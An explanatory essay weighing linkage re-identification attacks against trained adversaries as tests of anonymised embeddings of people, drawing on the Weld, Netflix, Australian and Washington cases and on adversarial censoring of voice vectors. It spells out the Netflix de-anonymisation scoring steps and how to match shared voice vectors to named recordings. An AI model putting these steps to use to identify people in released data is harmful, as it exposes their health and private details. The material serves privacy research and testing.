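# Should re-identification attacks be the benchmark for anonymised learned representations of people?

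## Released records, learned representations and the two tests

De-identification removes identifying details from data about people so that others can use the data without learning whose they are. Hospitals do it before they share patient records with researchers, and statistical offices do it before they publish survey answers. For decades the data were mostly tables. Organisations now also store and share learned representations, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a person's voice, face, writing or records. These lists contain no names and mean nothing to a human reader, and their owners often call them anonymous. Whether they are right depends on the test, and researchers use two quite different ones, the first developed for tables and the second for neural networks.

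### How linkage breaks a table

Removing the names from a set of records is easy, but the remaining columns can still identify people. A quasi-identifier is a value, such as a birth date or postcode, that does not identify a person by itself but can in combination with others. Suppose a hospital publishes five records without names, and a public register, similar to an electoral roll, lists everyone's name, birth year, sex and postcode. The first five columns of the table are the hospital's release, and an attacker has filled in the last column from the register.

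| Record | Birth year | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis | People in the register with the same three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1961 | F | 4021 | Parkinson's disease | Anna Holm |
| 2 | 1985 | M | 4021 | Depression | Peter Lund, Omar Said |
| 3 | 1985 | M | 4021 | Depression | Peter Lund, Omar Said |
| 4 | 1974 | F | 4033 | Asthma | Ruth Berg, Clara Voss |
| 5 | 1990 | M | 4033 | Laryngeal cancer | Nobody |

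Filling in that column is a linkage attack. The attacker matches a released record to auxiliary data, which is information about people that the attacker holds from outside the release. In 1997, Latanya Sweeney used a voter list in much the same way to find a Massachusetts governor's hospital record.

Record 1 fits one person, so the attacker concludes that it is Anna Holm's and that Holm has Parkinson's disease. This is re-identification, establishing which person a record belongs to. The attacker can't tell which of records 2 and 3 is Lund's and which is Said's, but both list depression, so the attacker concludes that both people have it. This is attribute inference, learning a fact about a person from a release, whether or not one identifies the person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in its 2023 guidance on de-identifying government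 data, calling the two identity disclosure and attribute disclosure.

All of this assumes that the register is complete, and record 5 shows that it isn't. Another woman born in 1961 may live in postcode 4021 without appearing in the register, in which case record 1 could be hers. In *SoK*, a survey of 94 attacks on datasets, Powar and Beresford (2023) stress that a match between two sources is only as reliable as the evidence that the person is in both.

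A publisher can make linkage harder by coarsening the columns until every combination of quasi-identifier values occurs in at least k records, a property called k-anonymity. Records 2 and 3 already meet it for k = 2, but they still reveal the depression diagnosis because both contain it. Someone must also decide first which columns are quasi-identifiers, and the dangerous ones are not always obvious. NIST describes a table of medical test results that still lists the room and time of each visit. Anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can re-identify the patients. Since nobody can know whether such a list exists, NIST advises against using the word "anonymization".

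### What an encoder produces

An encoder is the network that turns the original data into the representation. For a voice recording, software first cuts the audio into short slices and measures the energy of each slice in a range of frequency bands. The network then combines these measurements, layer by layer, into the representation. In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, a Mayo Clinic study, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) used an encoder that outputs 192 numbers for each recording. Such a list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 192 dimensions.

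The numbers an encoder produces depend on what its makers trained it to do. The encoder in the Mayo study was trained to tell apart the speakers in VoxCeleb, a collection of interview clips from more than 7,000 people, mostly celebrities, so its vectors are good for recognising people. *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* (Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues, 2019) studied an encoder trained to transcribe speech. In the setup it envisaged, a device would run the encoder and send only the representation to a cloud service, which would turn it into text. Transcription does not require the encoder to preserve the speaker's identity, but training for it does not guarantee that the identity is removed.

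A vector differs from a row in the hospital's table in ways that matter for linkage. It has no named columns, and its 57th number isn't age, pitch or anything else one could look up in a register. Retraining the same network from a different random start will usually change what that number tracks. The information is in how the vectors lie relative to one another. Rotating all the vectors in a file together would change nearly every number but leave the distances between them exactly the same.

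The same person's vector also changes from one recording to the next. In a simplified example with three numbers per vector, a patient's recording might give (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) on Monday and (0.7, 0.2, 0.7) on Thursday, while a different patient's gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). A common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The first patient's two recordings score 0.99, while Monday's recording and the other patient's score 0.41. Real recordings are harder to match. *On Barriers to Archival Audio Processing* (2025), which tested speaker vectors on radio recordings of public figures, found that the vectors vary a great deal with the recording channel and the language spoken. An attacker therefore has to decide how similar two vectors must be to count as a match, rather than look for an equal value as with a postcode,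 and will sometimes get it wrong.

### A hospital that shares vectors

Suppose a hospital's voice clinic records its patients reading aloud. The hospital runs the recordings through an encoder, averages the results into one vector per patient, and shares a file with outside researchers. Each row contains one patient's vector and throat diagnosis. The file has no names, birth years or postcodes, and the recordings stay in the hospital. Is the file anonymous?

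At least one project has decided against releasing learned representations of its participants. Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge2AI-Voice*, released voice data and clinical details from 1,370 participants in the United States and Canada to researchers who sign a data use agreement. The release includes spectrograms, which chart a sound's frequencies over time, with every second time step deleted to make speakers harder to identify. It omits the raw audio, which researchers must apply for separately, and speaker embeddings, which the project considered "highly identifying". The project treated the embeddings as riskier than the much larger spectrograms, which makes sense if the encoder was built solely to capture what distinguishes one speaker from another. The risk is less clear for a vector that comes from another kind of encoder or has been altered to hide the speaker,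 so it needs to be tested.

### Two ways to test the file

One way is to train a model to predict the patient's identity or an attribute from the vectors. The tester trains the model on most of the vectors for which the answer is known and checks its predictions on the rest. If it does no better than guessing, the vectors pass. Depression is a realistic example of an attribute to test. Bensoussan and colleagues note that people with depression tend to speak in a lower and more monotonous voice, so a vector released for throat research may contain information about it. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) used such a model as an adversary, and its success served as a signal for training their encoder to hide the attribute. One of their datasets held about 100,000 US hospital records. The representation was meant to help predict whether a patient would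 be readmitted, while the adversary was trained to predict whether the patient was white.

The other way is to attempt linkage. The attacker starts with auxiliary data from outside the file, which for voices means recordings of people whose names are known. The attacker runs these through an encoder to build a gallery of known people, then compares every vector in the hospital's file with every vector in the gallery and accepts the pairs that are similar enough. Wiepert and colleagues simulated this with VoxCeleb speakers. In their largest gallery, they compared 163 unnamed speakers with 7,205 named ones, making nearly 1.2 million comparisons. Only five people were in both groups, so only five pairs were correct, and an attacker in that position wouldn't know how many to look for.

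Both tests use trained networks, but they require different data and measure different things. Attribute inference requires labelled vectors, while re-identification requires outside data about the same people. A model that detects depression in row 12 has inferred an attribute of an unidentified person. An attacker who matches row 12 to an interview with Anna Holm has re-identified Holm, and can then read the throat diagnosis in the next column. Either test can succeed when the other fails. A vector might hold no trace of depression and still match its owner's interview, or it might reveal depression when no named recording of its owner exists.

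When the thing to predict is identity, the two tests look more alike, and it matters a lot whom the tester tests on. In a closed-set test, the people to be recognised were among those the attacking model was trained on. In an open-set test, they were not. Srivastava and colleagues ran both. For the closed-set test they trained a classifier on 251 speakers and gave it new utterances by the same 251. Its only possible outputs are those 251 names, so the natural score is accuracy, and blind guessing gets about 0.4%. For the open-set test they took 29 other speakers, enrolled about a minute of speech from each, and had the attacker judge whether further utterances came from the same speaker as an enrolled sample. An attacker with the hospital's file would normally be in this second position, since the patients are strangers to whatever model the attacker has trained. (Powar and Beresford mention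 "open-world" and "closed-world" evaluations, which are about something else: whether the attacker's target might be missing from the released file.)

### The equal error rate

An open-set test has no fixed list of names to be right or wrong about, so it needs another score. Each comparison yields a similarity, and the attacker picks a threshold above which to declare a match. Say the attacker tries out 100 pairs of recordings in which both come from the same patient, and 1,000 pairs in which they come from different patients, with these invented results:

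| Similarity required for a match | Missed matches, of 100 same-person pairs | False matches, of 1,000 different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 (4%) | 220 (22%) |
| 0.6 | 10 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 0.7 | 25 (25%) | 30 (3%) |

A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the rate of each error at the threshold where the two rates are equal, here 10%. An attacker whose similarity scores were pure noise would have an EER of 50%. A lower EER means a stronger attacker, so the hospital wants it to be high.

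The equal error rate (EER) is very low for undisguised voices. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (2022) tested recordings of more than 3,800 people with and without speech disorders, and *CANDOR* (2026), which documents a collection of impaired speech, reports that study's average EER as 0.89%. The EER is also a standard measure for attempts to disguise voices. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (2026), written for a voice anonymisation contest, measures the privacy of each entry by the EER of an attacker trained on anonymised speech.

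The rate applies to each comparison, and an attacker makes many. *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits* (2024) calculates the effect for an EER of 4.02% and 2,741 speakers. Someone searching the whole set for one person would expect about 110 false matches and would find the true match 96% of the time. The EER is also a single figure for a whole group, but *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) found that the risk to each speaker varies with the attacker's model, the anonymisation system and the amount of speech available.

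### The question and four answers

Outsiders have used linkage to put names back on released tables. Should linkage also be the benchmark for the hospital's vectors, or is it enough that a trained model fails to predict identity or depression from them?

One view is that linkage should be the benchmark, because a file is anonymous only if people with realistic outside information try to match it to individuals and fail. Another is that a trained adversary is the right test, because it directly measures whether the vector contains what its owner wants to hide. A third is that only a mathematical bound on what any attacker could learn is sufficient, because experiments test only particular attackers. A fourth is that the test depends on who holds the data, in line with European data protection law, under which identifiability depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone.

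## The view that linkage should be the benchmark

The case for this view is based mostly on past failures. Several publishers removed the names from a file about people, decided it was safe, and released it. Someone else then matched the rows to information the publisher hadn't considered. If anonymous files fail this way, a test that excludes outside information will miss the problem, whether the file holds birth dates or the output of a neural network.

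### Three columns and a voter list

In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission released the hospital records of state employees to researchers. It had deleted names and addresses, and the governor, William Weld, assured the public that this protected patients. According to Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015), deleting these details was the best practice of the time. But each record still included the patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

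Sweeney, then a graduate student, began with mental arithmetic. There are 56,940 possible combinations of 365 birthdays, two sexes and roughly 78 years of life, but the average ZIP code has only about 25,000 residents, so many people should be the only person in their ZIP code with their combination. To test this, Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived, which gave the name, address, birth date, sex and ZIP code of 54,805 voters. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, quotes the usual account, in which six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. One hospital record had the same birth date, sex and ZIP code.

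Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used the 1990 census to examine whether Weld was unusual nationally. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* page, birth date, sex and ZIP code probably made 216 million of 248 million Americans unique, or 87%. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* used the 2000 census and found 63% for ZIP code. The gap is large, but even the lower figure means that three columns most publishers would have left in made a majority of the population unique.

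### k-anonymity, and why more columns defeat it

Sweeney's attack inspired k-anonymity, which coarsens quasi-identifiers until at least k records share each combination of values. This can work very well with three columns. The US health privacy rules that took effect in 2003 apply a similar idea, allowing only the year of birth and, in most places, the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that under those rules Weld would have been one of about 7,300 men with the same values.

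Grouping works poorly when a file has hundreds or thousands of columns and an attacker might know any of them, because each extra column splits the groups further. Nineteen yes-or-no facts allow 524,288 combinations, more than one for each person in a file of 480,000. To put everyone in a group of even two, the publisher would have to erase most of the information that makes the data useful. Keeping only the popular columns doesn't help much, because in records of purchases or films, the unpopular items are so numerous that together they make up most of the entries.

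Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, argue that nobody can list the quasi-identifiers of such a file in advance, because they differ from person to person, depending on what the attacker happens to know about each one. For example, one subscriber might mention a documentary to a colleague, and another might review a horror film on a blog.

### The Netflix attack, step by step

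Their main example was a file that Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published in October 2006 for a contest to improve its film recommendations. It contained 100,480,507 dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers. Netflix had removed all customer details, and said the file was also safe because it covered only a small sample of subscribers and some of the data had been altered. Netflix told the public that even someone who knew all their own ratings "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data".

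The alterations were slight. Narayanan and Shmatikov found two of their acquaintances in the file and compared the published ratings with the real ones. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one, and at most 5 of 229 for the other.

Suppose an attacker knows roughly how someone rated three films and when. The attack gives every record in the file a score, as follows.

1. **Compare each film.** If the candidate record contains the film, it earns e^(−rating gap/1.5) + e^(−gap in days/30). A perfect match earns 2, and the points fall gradually as the ratings or dates drift apart. A film missing from the record earns nothing. (The paper prints the exponents without a minus sign or absolute value, but the score only makes sense with both.)
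2. **Give rare films more weight.** The attacker multiplies each film's points by 1/log(number of subscribers who rated it). Having seen a blockbuster says little about who someone is, while having seen a film with 200 ratings says a lot.
3. **Add up the points** for each record.
4. **Check that the winner stands out.** The attacker takes the gap between the best and second-best scores and divides it by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is below 1.5, the attack reports no match.

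Here is the scoring for two candidate records, with invented films:

| Film, and number of subscribers who rated it | Weight | Record X | Record Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster, 150,000 | 0.084 | Same rating and date: 2.00 | One star and 10 days off: 1.23 |
| Documentary, 2,000 | 0.132 | Not rated: 0 | Same rating, 3 days off: 1.90 |
| Obscure drama, 200 | 0.189 | Not rated: 0 | Same rating, 14 days off: 1.63 |
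| Weighted total | | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Record Y scores much higher than record X, although none of Y's three entries is an exact match and X matches the blockbuster perfectly. The blockbuster match adds almost nothing to X's score. If the next-best record in the file scores 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.05, Y leads by 5 standard deviations and the attacker accepts it. If the next-best record scores 0.60, Y leads by only 1.2 standard deviations and the attacker does not accept it.

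That last step addresses Netflix's argument about sampling. About seven in eight subscribers weren't in the file, so the best-scoring record might be only the closest match among other people's records. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting the target's record and running the attack again. It usually returned no match, which was correct.

They also proved how many facts are enough for a simpler version of the attack, which keeps only records that fit everything the attacker knows. Suppose any clearly different record agrees with the target on fewer than half of the target's facts. The probability that such a record fits m randomly chosen facts is then below (1/2)^m, and the probability that any of N records does so is below N × (1/2)^m. Bringing that bound below 1% takes 26 facts for the Netflix file and would take 35 for a file of 300 million people. The attacker needs only one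 more fact each time the number of records doubles, so a larger file gives the people in it little extra protection.

The assumption that records differ from one another is fair for films. For most subscribers, no other record in the file had a similarity score above 0.5, even when the score counted only which films they had rated. The attack needed far fewer than 26 facts. With eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days, it singled out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to three days, it singled out 68%. Without dates, it singled out 84% from eight ratings, six of them correct, provided the films were outside the 500 most popular.

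These percentages come from simulating what an attacker might know. The researchers took facts from a record, added errors, and searched for the record again. Their test with real outside data was much smaller. They collected the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a site where people often post under their own names, and found two convincing matches. In those two cases, the best match scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than 2. Gaps as large as 28 and 15 are hard to explain by chance, but nobody confirmed the two identities, and the sample was too small to estimate what share of IMDb users the attack could find. One of the two matched records revealed apparent political and religious views that the user's public ratings did not. According to Sweeney, the work led to action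 by the US Federal Trade Commission and a lawsuit that Netflix settled.

### Phone traces and medical bills

Phone location data can also single people out, even though commuting sounds more uniform than taste in films. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of such data for 1.5 million people and reported that four points were enough to single out 95% of them. Each point was the antenna nearest to the phone in a given hour. The data came from a small European country in 2006 and 2007, according to The Journalist's Resource's summary of the paper. Data of this kind seem safe because they contain no names, home addresses or phone numbers.

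Blurring the data helped little. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that even in a file of 20 million people, four points would single out at least 73% and five points at least 90%. These results show how little an attacker would need to know to single someone out, but they don't identify anyone by name. The attacker would still have to find out where a particular person was at four particular times.

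The Australian Department of Health did more to protect its data than Massachusetts or Netflix did. In August 2016 it published the medical and pharmaceutical bills of 10% of Australians, about 2.9 million people, from 1984 to 2014. It encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, removed some rare events and shifted every date by up to two weeks. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) describe how they broke the encryption of the doctors' numbers, after which the department took the file offline. They then showed that they could look for patients without decrypting anything.

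Teague began by searching for her own record. The file had 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Matching on the birth years of two children reduced that to 59, and adding the state of residence reduced it to 23. No record matched the children's exact birthdays, even allowing for the two-week shift, so Teague was not in the file. If she had been, those few facts would have been enough to find her.

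The researchers did the same for public figures, using Wikipedia pages and news stories about children, sports injuries and operations. Of 43 searches, 7 returned exactly one record. More blurring would not have fixed this without making the data less useful. Childbirth dates alone made more than 55,000 women in the file unique. Shifting the dates by up to 28 days would still have left 30,000 unique. Shifting them by up to 90 days would have left more than 9,000 unique and made the dates useless for many studies of pregnancy.

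Culnane and colleagues think three or four of the seven matches were correct. One match depended on a single operation in May. Separate national statistics listed only one such operation that month for a patient of that sex, age range and state, but they listed two more in April. The department had shifted the dates in its data, which could have moved either of those into May, so the chance of a mistake was as high as two in three. In another case, the researchers found a record that seemed to belong to a senator who had caught tuberculosis, which is rare in Australia. The national statistics then showed four tuberculosis tests in the right place and period, and the match turned out to be false.

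*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), by the same team, recounts that the health minister reportedly said the release had compromised no patient information, and that the privacy commissioner's office found the patients "not reasonably identifiable". The team replies that it had confidently re-identified several patients. Going by its 2017 figures, the number was three or four, and the researchers could not be sure of every one.

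### Was the governor's record really the governor's?

Barth-Jones raises the same doubt about the most famous match. The voter list covered only 55% of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents. Weld was the only man on the list with his birth date and ZIP code, but an unregistered man might have shared them. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 shared his birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62%. Slightly smaller estimates of the number of men raise that to 66%, and Barth-Jones concludes that the match had about a 35% chance of being wrong.

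The basic point is right, but the figure looks too high. The calculation treats all 173 men as possible doubles, but the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. If about 35% of them were unregistered, Barth-Jones's own estimate for adults in the city, the chance of a hidden double drops to around 15%.

When a publisher releases only a sample, it can always say that a matching record might belong to somebody other than the person being sought. Netflix made this argument, and it was the reason for doubting most of the Australian matches. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) wanted to estimate the probability that such a match is correct.

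Their method first learns from the sample how common each value is in each column and how the columns go together. From that it estimates p, the probability that a random member of the population has exactly the target's combination of values, including combinations that the sample contains only once. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares the combination is (1 − p)^(n−1). Even if someone does, the attacker may still be right, half the time with one double and a third of the time with two. Averaging over the possible number of doubles gives the chance that a match is correct:

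(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (n × p)

From Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, the estimated chance that he was unique is 58%, and the chance of a correct match is 77%, without using the voter list to rule anyone out. If the hospital records had also given his number of children, five, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

Rocher and colleagues tested the method on 210 populations built from censuses and surveys, using 1% of each. When it put a record's chance of being unique above 95%, it was wrong 6.7% of the time on average. They also estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. They wrote "Americans" in the abstract, but the calculation covered only that state. Releasing only a sample therefore protects people quite well when the file has three columns, but hardly at all when it has fifteen, provided the attacker knows all fifteen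 and they are correct. The method also assumes that the released records are a random sample, which hospital patients are not, or that the publisher supplies weights to correct for the difference.

Barth-Jones's second criticism, which is more relevant to this view, is that the voter list was unnecessary because anyone could have picked out Weld's record from the news alone. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, in front of cameras, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis. Hardly any other patient gets that kind of coverage.

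But newspaper reports are outside information too, so if they were enough to find Weld, the commission had overlooked two sources of auxiliary data. Sweeney later tested whether local news could also identify ordinary patients. Washington State sold a file of its 2011 hospital stays for $50, with 648,384 records and 88 fields but no names. Sweeney collected news stories from that year about people taken to hospital, most of them after road accidents, and used public records to add their birth dates and ZIP codes. A program then looked for hospital records that fitted each person and accepted a match only if there was exactly one. It matched 35 of 81 people, or 43%. Ten of the 35 records included sensitive details that had little to do with the accident, such as drug dependency or venereal disease.

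A reporter picked 14 of the matched patients and reached eight by phone, and all eight confirmed that the records were theirs. This is better evidence than the Netflix or Australian studies have, though the paper's abstract overstates it by saying a third party verified all the matches. The result also counters the objection that only governors are at risk. It doesn't show that the newer federal health privacy rules fail, because those rules do not bind the states, and Washington's file was more detailed than they would have allowed.

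### From rows to vectors

Some of the publishers in these cases were careful. Massachusetts checked that no names were left, Netflix relied on sampling and altering its data, and the Australians encrypted, deleted and blurred theirs. All of these checks could be done by looking only at the file, but the voter list, the film site, the Wikipedia pages and the local newspapers were outside it. Powar and Beresford go further and argue that every attack on a dataset gains new information through some kind of linkage. If they are right, a test without outside data leaves out what makes the attacks work.

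On the linkage view, the hospital that shares voice vectors is in much the same position. It should be the first to compare the vectors with interviews, podcasts or videos in which the patients speak under their own names, because the absence of names from the data and the failure of a trained model don't show whether that comparison would identify anyone.

k-anonymity offers little help here, since a vector has no obvious quasi-identifiers to coarsen. The Netflix attack fits much better. It compares whole records, tolerates errors in every entry, and doesn't need anyone to decide beforehand which entries are dangerous. Narayanan and Shmatikov even define the similarity of two records as a generalisation of cosine similarity. Their required gap between best and second-best would also be useful to an attacker who has a million comparisons to make and must avoid drowning in false matches.

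The parallel has limits. The Netflix attack could match records by film title because titles were the same on both sites, but an attacker can't match a vector without an encoder that produces comparable ones. The attack also worked because subscribers' records were so unlike one another. That may not be true of vectors altered to hide the speaker, and past attacks on anonymised tables don't show whether it is.

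A linkage test is also only as good as the outside data it uses. Barth-Jones cites a 2011 study for the US health department in which a team tried to re-identify about 15,000 patients whose records met the newer federal rules. Using commercial data about the population, the team correctly matched two. Barth-Jones argues that this shows the rules work. Sweeney objects that the team merely repeated the attack on Weld against data that had been changed under the rules to stop that attack. In her view, the experiment therefore "over-fitted" to an old method and ignored others that might have done better.

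That objection is a good one, but it applies to linkage as a benchmark too. A file may resist linkage to one set of outside data but not to the next, just as it may resist one trained model but not another. A successful linkage proves that the file isn't anonymous, while a failed one shows only that this attacker didn't link it using these sources. If the hospital matched its vectors only against celebrity interviews, it would learn very little about the risk to a patient who posts videos every week.

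## The view that a trained adversary is the right test

A hospital can't collect every recording its patients have posted, so a linkage test always leaves out some of what a real attacker might use. Training a network to predict a secret, such as depression, from the vectors avoids this problem because it needs no outside recordings. Edwards and Storkey built such a network into the training of the encoder and wrote that minimising its performance "ensures there is little or no information in the representation" about the secret, but whether it does is the main point of dispute.

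### How adversarial censoring works

Adversarial censoring means training an encoder so that a second network, trained alongside it, fails to predict a chosen secret from the encoder's output. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber trained two networks against each other in a similar way. Edwards and Storkey applied the idea to sensitive attributes in 2015, and current work still follows their design.

In that design, an encoder turns each hospital record X into a vector Z. A task predictor estimates from Z whether the patient will return to hospital. A censoring adversary estimates from the same Z a secret S, in this case whether the patient is white. A decoder reconstructs the original record from Z, which keeps the vector useful for tasks nobody has thought of yet. One formula combines their results:

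L = αC + βD + γE

C is the decoder's squared error, E is the task predictor's error, and D measures how well the adversary does. If a is the probability the adversary gives to S = 1, then D is the average of S × log(a) + (1 − S) × log(1 − a). It is 0 for an adversary that is always certain and always right, and about −0.69 for one that always answers 50%. The weights α, β and γ set how much each goal counts. The developer wants the encoder, decoder and predictor that make L as small as possible, against the adversary that makes it as large as possible:

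min (encoder, decoder, predictor) max (adversary) L

If L contained only D, the best encoder would give every patient the same vector, which would hide the secret perfectly but be useless. The other two terms prevent this, so the weights determine how much usefulness the developer gives up for secrecy.

Ideally, the developer would train the best possible adversary after every small change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey call this "unrealistic" and alternate instead:

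1. Run a random batch of records through all four networks.
2. Adjust the adversary so that it predicts S better, and leave the other networks alone.
3. Run a new batch and adjust the encoder, decoder and predictor so that L falls, leaving the adversary alone.
4. Repeat until the training time runs out.

The adversary and the encoder are hard to balance during training. An adversary that is too good gives the encoder only a weak signal about how to change, and a poor one gives an uninformative signal. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%.

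In speech research, developers typically use a shortcut called gradient reversal, which *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, describes as the foundational strategy. A gradient shows which way to change each adjustable number in a network to reduce an error. The developer inserts a layer between the encoder and the adversary that passes vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the returning gradients by −λ. A single update then trains the adversary to find the secret and the encoder to hide it. The number λ does the same job as β.

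Yan, Simons and Urovi (2026), in *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations*, used gradient reversal on voice recordings that patients with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) made with a phone app. They wanted vectors that show whether a patient is having a flare-up but hide who is speaking. Their loss is the flare-up classifier's loss minus λ times the speaker classifier's loss. They tried five values of λ from 0.01 to 1 and kept the one that, on a validation set, best combined diagnosis with hiding the speaker. Kenne, Anaadumba and Alam (2026), in *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech*, censored speaker identity in a similar way while preserving pitch, loudness, pauses and speaking rate. They then added noise to the 80% of dimensions least related to those features, because censoring may leave traces of the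 speaker.

In *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, Knobbout (2022) criticises choosing the weight by trial and error. The effect of a given weight is not known in advance, and the weight does not guarantee secrecy and is hard to justify to anyone outside the project. Knobbout would instead set a limit, for example that a very competent adversary must not exceed 60% accuracy in predicting an applicant's gender from a loan application. The developer would then look for the most useful encoder that stays within the limit.

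### Wrong answers and fresh attackers

An encoder can defeat its adversary without hiding anything. Suppose an adversary gives the correct sex a probability of 99%, and the encoder then changes so that women's vectors look the way men's used to, and vice versa. The adversary now gives the correct answer a probability of 1%. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the truth, rises to 6.6 bits, whereas guessing would score 1 bit. The training formula rewards this change, but the vectors contain as much information as before, and an attacker only has to reverse the answers. *Optimal Obfuscation Mechanisms via Machine Learning* (2019) describes this problem and replaces cross-entropy with a measure that swapping labels does not affect.

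Other researchers train the encoder to make the adversary unsure. *SISER* (2026), a paper on recognising emotion in speech, trains the encoder to make a speaker classifier give every speaker the same probability. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, put extra weight on making the adversary confuse each person with the people who look most like them, since confusing them with people who look quite different would be too easy.

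After training, the developer reports how well the vectors do the useful task and how well an adversary recovers the secret. The adversary used in training is a poor choice for this test. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026), a study of listeners' responses in conversation, warns that this adversary's accuracy can fall to chance while the vectors still contain recoverable identity. It recommends freezing the encoder, training a fresh classifier (a post-hoc attacker) on the finished vectors, and reporting that classifier's result.

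Accuracy can also mislead when the sensitive attribute is rare. If 5% of patients have depression, a model that always predicts "no" is 95% accurate but has learned nothing about which patients have it. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, therefore measure an adversary's advantage, which is the difference between how often it predicts "yes" for people with the attribute and for people without it. Always predicting "no" scores 0, and a perfect adversary scores 1.

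### What the adversary's score proves

Information theory gives a precise meaning to "little or no information". The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about a secret S before anyone sees the vector, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector Z. The leak is the difference between them, called the mutual information:

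I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

Suppose the secret is which of 251 equally likely speakers made a recording, as in the closed-set test by Srivastava and colleagues. H(S) is then log₂ 251, or about 7.97 bits. Vectors that always revealed the speaker would leave no uncertainty, so they would leak all 7.97 bits.

Computing H(S | Z) would require the true probability of every speaker given every possible vector, which nobody has. A trained adversary provides estimates of those probabilities. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, use a standard result that splits the adversary's cross-entropy into two parts:

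cross-entropy = H(S | Z) + average error of the estimates

The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the adversary's, which is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(S | Z), and it follows that

I(Z; S) ≥ H(S) − cross-entropy

The tester has to measure an adversary's cross-entropy on new recordings, because the adversary can memorise the ones it was trained on. If the cross-entropy is 3 bits, the vectors leak at least 4.97 bits. If the adversary can do no better than assign each speaker a probability of 1/251, its cross-entropy is 7.97 bits and the vectors leak at least 0 bits, which is true of any vectors. Only the failure of the best possible adversary proves that nothing leaks, because the error term is zero only for that adversary.

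A small example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the hospital releases two numbers per patient, and these four types of patient are equally common:

| First number | Second number | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | No |
| −1 | 1 | No |

Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, gives every patient a 50% chance of depression because no weight on either number improves its predictions. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, the same as H(S), so it shows only that the leak is at least zero. But multiplying the two numbers reveals the diagnosis every time, so the true leak is 1 bit.

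Censoring makes such gaps more likely because it trains the encoder to lower the adversary's score. The encoder can do this by removing information or by rearranging it so that this particular adversary can't recover it. Gupta and colleagues call it a "fundamental problem" that the method minimises a lower bound when a guarantee would need an upper bound. They also found that simply rescaling the numbers in some censored vectors made the secret easy to predict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, prove the same inequality and conclude that the remaining leak is unknown.

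Even researchers who want guarantees have to approximate the optimal adversary. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) defines one, then trains an approximately optimal version for its fairness test. Klein and Nabi accept that no guarantee against every unseen attacker is possible, so "ensures" was too strong a word. A score at chance is evidence that the secret is hard to read, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the adversary was.

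### Harms that linkage misses

None of this favours linkage, since a failed linkage also shows only that one attacker failed. An adversary test does have the advantage of a clear question. The hospital decides which harm it wants to prevent, then trains several strong attackers on labelled vectors it already holds. It doesn't have to guess which patients have podcasts, and it gets an answer before it releases anything.

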